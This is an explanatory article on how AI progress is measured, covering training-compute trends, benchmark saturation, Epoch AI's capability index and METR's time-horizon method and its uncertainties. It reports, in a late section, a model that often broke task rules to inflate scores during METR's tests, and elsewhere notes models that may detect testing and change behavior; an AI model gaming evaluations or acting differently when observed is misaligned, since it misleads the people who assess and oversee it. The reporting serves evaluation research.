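# Measuring the course of AI development, and why observers disagree about how far it has gone

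## What is AI's development trajectory, and what can be measured about it?

The development trajectory of artificial intelligence (AI) is how some measured property of AI systems, or of the industry that builds them, changes over time. The property may be the computing power used to train a new system, the score of the best system on a test, or the share of people who use such systems at work. Each has its own trajectory, and they need not move together. Public discussion mostly concerns frontier models, which are trained AI programs, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, at or near the highest capability reached so far. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts twenty models, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that have held the lead since early 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4 lost it.

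AI's development path results from the combined decisions of companies, investors, governments, researchers and users, and no single body plans it. People now put considerable effort into measuring it, largely because anyone who hopes to prevent a harm needs something to watch before it occurs.

### Four things that people call progress

The inputs to AI development are computing power (usually called "compute"), money and skilled staff, all comparatively easy to count. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Some inputs are visible well before anyone uses them. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI (2026) follows the construction through satellite images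 and permit records. Executives decide how much to spend, investors whether to back them, chip makers how much to produce, and governments whether to grant permits and allow exports. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to buyers other than the frontier companies.

In most published charts, capability means performance on tests. Research staff at the AI companies decide how to train a model, and company leaders decide when to release it. The release date affects measurement because outsiders can usually test only public models. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez mentions three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had seen. Measured capability also depends on the people who write the tests, because they choose what counts as a task and what counts as success. Capability can also rise without a matching rise in inputs.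 In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in October 2025 that the year's large gains on mathematics and science questions had come mostly without bigger training runs.

Usefulness in real work is harder to establish. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools with software developers. According to The Indian Express, the developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower, which suggests that self-reports can be unreliable. In early 2026 METR estimated that the tools were probably making developers about 20% faster. Employers and workers decide whether to use AI, and they may hold back even when a model is capable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May 2026 that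 a new record on METR's tests would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over the work.

AI's effects on society include changes in employment, scientific output, crime and public trust. Channel 24's *Отчет Стэнфорда*, a summary of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), reports that employment among American programmers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% while the number of senior specialists has grown. Such figures measure a change but not its cause. Legislators, regulators, courts, schools and users all shape these effects, sometimes years after a company decided to train the model.

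### Level, rate and acceleration

The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year for six years. Its level is its value at a given moment, its rate is the change in the level over a year, and its acceleration is the change in that rate. The last two columns give the height of the curve on two charts, each 60 mm tall.

| Year | Level | Gain over the year | Change in the gain | Height, ordinary axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
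|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | 0.9 mm | 0 mm |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | | 1.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.8 mm | 20 mm |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7.5 mm | 30 mm |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 15 mm | 40 mm |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 30 mm | 50 mm |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 60 mm | 60 mm |

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. The curve is only 7.5 mm high by year 3, so an observer at that point would see little happening. Half of the total height is added in the final year, which makes the growth look explosive. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so each doubling adds 10 mm and the series forms a straight line. Growth looks steady, even slow, though the last 10 mm stand for a gain of 32 units, more than the gains of all the earlier years combined.

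The ordinary chart also makes exponential growth look as if it has just taken off, whenever the chart is drawn. If someone had drawn it in year 4, with 16 at the top, it would have had much the same shape, flat for a while and then steep at the end.

This series accelerates when measured in plain units, because the yearly gain keeps rising, but not when measured in doublings, because the rate stays at one a year. People who say that AI progress is accelerating usually mean that the doubling time itself is shrinking, which makes the line curve upward even on a logarithmic scale. The best-known case is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate. The Indian Express gives its doubling time as roughly seven months at first and three to four months more recently, which means yearly growth rose from about 3.3-fold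 to between 8-fold and 16-fold.

The same growth rate can also appear in different forms. Epoch AI lists the growth in training compute as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### Benchmarks, saturation and confidence intervals

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model attempts the same tasks, so their scores can be compared. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, which is the score people reach.

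A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that tests intended to last for years now saturate within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts in over 100 fields, leading systems answered about 5% correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by that October, according to Bengio and colleagues. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists a score of 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, with tools allowed. In the same comparison, the two models scored 95% and 90% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, so a successor to the higher-scoring model could gain at most 5 points, however much better it was.

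Test makers respond with harder tests, but scores on the new tests do not continue the trend line from the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. Measuring a trend over many years requires a way to combine results from different tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks.

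Scores are also uncertain, and a confidence interval shows by how much. It is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated measurements, often 90% or 95%. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. That range is fairly narrow, but the difference compounds. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by nearly 7,800.

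Uncertainty intervals for capability can be much wider. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so little remained to set an upper limit. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artifact. METR (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty to the tasks, since there were only about 230 and none was over 30 hours long. The choice of curve to fit through the results adds more. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stated that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

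### Frontier AI in late 2026

The leading public models at the start of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Which is best depends on the test. When Fable launched in November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that it scored 69.9% on a coding benchmark, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Gemini led on a benchmark of business workflows. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that it scored 5.5 points above Fable on a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task.

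These systems can work for days and in large teams. In one Anthropic experiment, Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days. Together they produced a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop.

The remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. It also reports important areas where the model falls well behind people. Judgment seems to be one of them. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new evaluations, which METR's own researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them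 useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites an account in MIT Technology Review.

Two weeks earlier, METR had concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models themselves were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for this conclusion. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the reasoning.

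### From a test score to a risk

None of these figures measures danger directly. An observer who bases a warning on a benchmark has to infer an ability from the score, then a real-world effect from the ability, then a risk from the effect.

A score can overstate ability if the test questions were in the training data, or if a company tuned its model to the test. Stanford HAI notes that Meta faced both accusations over its Llama 4 model in 2025 and disputed them. Faulty questions also make scores less reliable. Stanford HAI reports that 2% to 42% of questions are invalid across nine widely used benchmarks, but its chart labels the figure as precision among 50 items. If that label is right, the 42% describes questions that a screening method had already flagged as suspicious, and the rate for the whole test would be lower. A score could also understate ability, because some models may recognize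 that they are being tested and change their behavior.

How much a measured ability affects real work depends on how closely that work resembles the test. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. A model with that horizon is comparable to a new hire with little background knowledge, not an experienced employee. The test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees a selection bias in this, because test makers need tasks that a computer can mark, and those tend to be tidy.

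Risk also depends on who can use an ability, what they want, and what defenses they meet. For example, Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Any paying subscriber can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organizations that want Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply. The risks differ because different people can use the same underlying ability.

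Each inference in the chain adds uncertainty. An observer who gives each of the three an independent 80% chance of holding should give only about a 51% chance that all three hold. This does not prove that AI is safe, since harm can also arise in ways that no benchmark covers.

People disagree about whether the chain holds, and for which measures. They also disagree about who can alter AI's trajectory. A company that slows down may delay a dangerous capability for everyone, or it may only lose its place to a rival. Another puzzle is why observers disagree when they have the same evidence. The Indian Express describes technology optimists who take METR's time-horizon chart as a sign that AGI is close, safety advocates who take it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure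 how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

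## How are many test results turned into one trend line?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both turn many test results into a trend line. Both are based on the idea that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the task. Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR measures it by how long the task takes people.

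### Epoch AI's index

The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would mislead, because models have taken different sets of tests, and 60% on a hard test may be worth more than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation, which in simplified notation is:

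score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability. This is the number that Epoch AI publishes as the ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the level of difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

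Suppose α is 1. A model whose capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of σ(−1), or 27%. A model level with the benchmark should score 50%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. In practice, Epoch AI estimates capabilities from scores, so it would place a model that scores 27% about one unit below the benchmark.

Scores near either end of the curve are poor evidence. Going from 50% to 51% is a gain of 0.04 units, but going from 98% to 99% is a gain of 0.7 units, so a couple of faulty questions could shift the estimate a lot. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A new model that scored near 100% on almost every benchmark would not qualify until someone had tested it on harder ones.

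Slopes vary a good deal between tests. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a coding test built around unusual machine-learning problems, with the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper test sharply separates models close to its own level but is little help in comparing others, while the shallower test covers a wider range with less precision.

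The equation also lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1, and the difficulty of Test 1 is set to zero.

| | Score on Test 1 | Score on Test 2 | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Model Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model R | not tested | 73% | 3 |

Model P's 27% on Test 1 puts its capability one unit below that test's difficulty, and Model Q's 88% puts it two units above. Q also scored 50% on Test 2, so that test's difficulty must equal Q's capability, which is 2. Model R's 73% on Test 2 puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 3, which is four units ahead of P. The equation also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for P on Test 2 and about 95% for R on Test 1. Without a model like Q that took both tests, we couldn't tell whether R's 73% was a brilliant result or a poor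 one.

Such chains can connect models released years apart, even after the early tests have saturated. Real scores never agree so neatly, and the slopes are unknown too. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, along with how noisy each benchmark is, by looking for the combinations that make the observed scores most plausible overall. This gives each model a range of plausible values, and Epoch AI publishes their average and an interval containing 90% of them. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

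Epoch AI's announcement of the index describes a circular definition: models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. This circularity isn't a problem, because simultaneous equations can be solved for capability and difficulty together. But the scores don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the zero point and the unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

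Those two models therefore have no margin of error, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Ratios between scores are meaningless, so GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has 130. With the slopes above, the 20-point gap between them corresponds to a rise in predicted score from about 4% to 72% on ARC-AGI, and from about 23% to 59% on WeirdML. These figures do not show whether 20 points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

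The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its safety researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently. One use given in the paper is detecting a sudden acceleration in capabilities, which some people expect once AI automates AI research. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, also covers its unreleased models.

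A single number hides differences between skills. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at programming could have the same ECI as one with the opposite strengths. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which show such differences between those two fields.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, using a success rate of 50%. The measure is probably popular largely because people already understand its unit, human working time.

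METR first hires professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, and times them on self-contained tasks with the same instructions the AI gets. If several succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which for 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

The model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. METR gives the equation for the curve, which in simplified notation is:

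chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel out and the chance is 50%. This is the ECI equation with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR measures difficulty before any model has tried the task, so it can fit each model separately, and a new model cannot change the horizon of an old one. Epoch AI fits all the ECI estimates together, so new results can shift every estimate.

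The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a β of 1 gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours, while a shallower curve with a β of 0.6 gives about 1 hour 11 minutes. METR's March 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 were close to the second case. Observers disagree about whether the 50% or the 80% horizon is more useful. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

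A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person. Human time is also only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model, so a model with a 2-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every 2-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

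METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. The revised horizons predicted held-out results better. On this analysis, raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

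METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In the original 2025 analysis, exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR revised its collection of tasks and moved its tests to new software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly to deal with confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks on which a model could score without doing the work. METR then measured 14 of the 33 models again. Some of the others were no longer available.

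| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, 131 days means about 6.9-fold, and 89 days means about 17-fold. The choice of starting year therefore changes the estimated growth more than the revision did. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the revised trend from 2023, but none for the trend from 2024, which rests on less data.

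The revision shortened the doubling time from 2023 by a fifth, although no model had improved in the meantime. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new software had a comparatively small effect. The trend over the whole period hardly changed, perhaps partly because METR could not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old estimates at the start of the line.

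The additional long tasks improved precision for the best models, but this gain was soon lost as better models appeared. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon under the old version and 2.3 times under the revised one. The table lists METR's horizon estimates from the revised tasks. The figures down to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a statistical correction in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

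| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

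METR does not test every model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

### Testing for acceleration

A shorter doubling time in recent years suggests that progress has sped up, but the choice of starting point can make an uneven series appear to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more strictly, using four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

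Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each series. The simplest was one straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. (Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer.) A third allowed a single bend at whichever date best fit the data. The other five curved upward, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

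A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line because it can bend to fit random variation. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and checked them against later models. It then added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. Its main measure was the average size of the prediction error over the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance.

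Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a straight line from 2023 onward. The two-line curve did best across them. In that curve, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one meant to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

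The WeirdML results showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained recent models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

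The test is good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence about what happens next. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines. The lines imply that progress is steady again at a faster rate, while a curve such as a hyperbola implies that it will keep accelerating. Epoch AI says that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The two-line model also benefited from hindsight, since nobody in 2023 could have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

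The cause is just as hard to isolate, because developers made two changes over the same few months. They began giving models more computing power to answer questions, and they relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The three metrics that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

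### Where the measurements run out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops below 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model fails few of the long tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the shape of the curve relating success to task length depends on its results on shorter tasks.

This means that better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. LLMs sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it cross the 50% line at a longer task length. METR demonstrated the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

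The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked in a similar way. Its software had penalized steep curves, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR also tried other reasonable curves, some of which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks used the same steepness for every model.

A handful of tasks can move the estimate even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which its predecessor had always failed. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how few tasks there are, rather than training on the public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them,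 METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere.

The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated them. A rough correction for this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR puts little weight on the exact figure.

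*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, which tends to leave out the people who would have taken longest on a task. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

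Doubling times changed much less, by under 10% in every version of that analysis. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart is too high but its slope is unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, and METR's public data cannot rule this out.

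By May 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well. Its interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and much of that range was above the length of its longest task. METR then added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon, about 4 hours according to Naam, was still within the range of the tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June, because it often broke the rules of a task during METR's tests to get a better score. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

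| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The remaining results gave an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which is too high to be useful.

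METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, citing benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems sensible, but it meant using the trend to evaluate the model, when a new model's result would normally be used to test the trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, and cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

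Some observers have used the ECI to estimate time horizons that METR could not measure directly. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 15 more points would raise a model's horizon from 4 hours to 32. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's AECI in this way to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The rule comes from models that METR had measured, and nobody can yet check it directly on tasks of that length.

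METR itself responded by collecting harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues, who describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update, included some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier collection. Other new tasks are more open-ended, such as scoring philosophical arguments, at which the models did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new version.

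## Can these scales show how fast AI is improving?

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index looks like a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons, plotted in minutes on a linear scale, curve steeply upward, even though the two charts cover many of the same models. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that neither chart shows the true shape of AI progress. That would require a vertical axis on which equal distances always stand for equal gains in capability, and he thinks nobody has one.

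### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale only ranks things. A runner's second place shows that she was slower than the winner, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Going from 20°C to 30°C is half as big a change as going from 100°C to 120°C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios between its values are meaningful. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, those temperatures are 293 and 283, a difference of under 4%.

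Exam marks are harder to classify. They form a ratio scale when they count correct answers, since six right answers are 50% more than four, but they are only roughly ordinal as a measure of mathematical ability. A student with six right answers is probably a better mathematician than one with four, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better, because the two extra questions may have been much harder than the rest or hardly harder at all. Lewis points out that marks can rank students correctly even if they track ability only loosely, but they can show the size of the gap between students only if they track ability almost exactly.

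If four models released a year apart score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, and progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots gives 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2, and progress seems to slow down. The ranking is the same each time, so anyone who calls AI progress exponential, or says it is slowing, needs at least an interval scale. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale.

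### The curve behind the ECI

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Lewis objects that the equal steps come from an assumption about the link function, the S-shaped curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

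*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adopted that curve as a smooth version of a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The table shows what the curve and the line would each imply for four invented models on a test with a slope of 1. The straight line is as steep as the S-curve is at 50%.

| Model | Score | Gain in capability, S-curve | Gain in capability, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | | |
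| B | 70% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| C | 90% | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| D | 99% | 2.40 | 0.36 |

The S-curve shows larger gains with each new model, while the straight line shows steady progress that later slows. The paper's benchmark scores do little to settle which is right, because the two fits explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. Chess organizers once settled a similar choice by changing the curve behind their ratings, because weaker players were winning more often than the old one implied. AI scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for that kind of check.

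Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. The index draws on dozens of tests, so a model near the top of one is usually in the middle of another, and most reasonable curves would give a similar broad rise. He worries more about a second assumption, that the curves for all benchmarks have the same basic shape and differ only in difficulty and slope. If harder benchmarks had systematically different shapes, the same scores could hide a real acceleration or create a false one. Without a common shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

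Researchers could instead build an index only from benchmarks with equal slopes. Each extra point would then multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test, so the index would be an interval scale. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which is twice the odds of 1 to 2 for a model that scores 33%. But the scale would measure only success at answering benchmark questions, so a model with twice the odds on a programming test would not necessarily be twice as good at programming.

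One result also fits poorly with the claim about impressiveness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 might be twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. The paper offered two explanations: data on the older models were sparse, and the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later jump feel smaller. Lewis thinks the relative sizes of the gaps simply reflect the modeling assumptions. The published index starts in 2023, so it no longer includes the comparison.

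### Tests designed around current models

Benchmark designers want to tell existing models apart. *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that questions of similar difficulty distinguish models most finely, but only over a narrow range of ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* adds that a designer can cluster questions around one level of difficulty, so a ten-point gain early on may represent a different amount of progress from a ten-point gain later.

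The ECI's estimates of difficulty and slope allow for this, but they are based on little data. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Psychologists who build tests for people may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The paper acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would in effect double its weight.

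Lewis describes a kind of coevolution, in which companies build models to do well on tests and test makers write new tests to separate those models. If progress slowed while new tests measured ever finer differences, the index might still rise in a straight line. The equation can distinguish this from real progress only if its assumption about the shared curve is right.

### Minutes of human work

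METR's time horizon seems to avoid these problems, because a minute is the same length anywhere on the scale and zero minutes is a true zero. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of natural units like this. But Lewis found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with a much simpler measure, the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. The time horizon doubles with about every 6 extra percentage points. If a model went from 40% to 70%, its time horizon would therefore double about five times, a 32-fold increase.

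His explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. An adult may recall in a second a multiplication fact that a child needs a minute to work out, but may need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer in an afternoon. Research on human test-takers finds a similar pattern, with completion times that differ by multiples. METR's own engineers finished some maintenance tasks about ten times faster than the outsiders it had hired, yet few people would call them ten times as capable. If he is right, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the time horizon, and the exponential would describe human working times at least as much as AI.

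One of Lewis's examples assumes that capability is proportional to METR's 50% time horizon, which was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The 426-minute step between them would then be larger than the 293 minutes of progress made in the whole history of computing and AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 doublings from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

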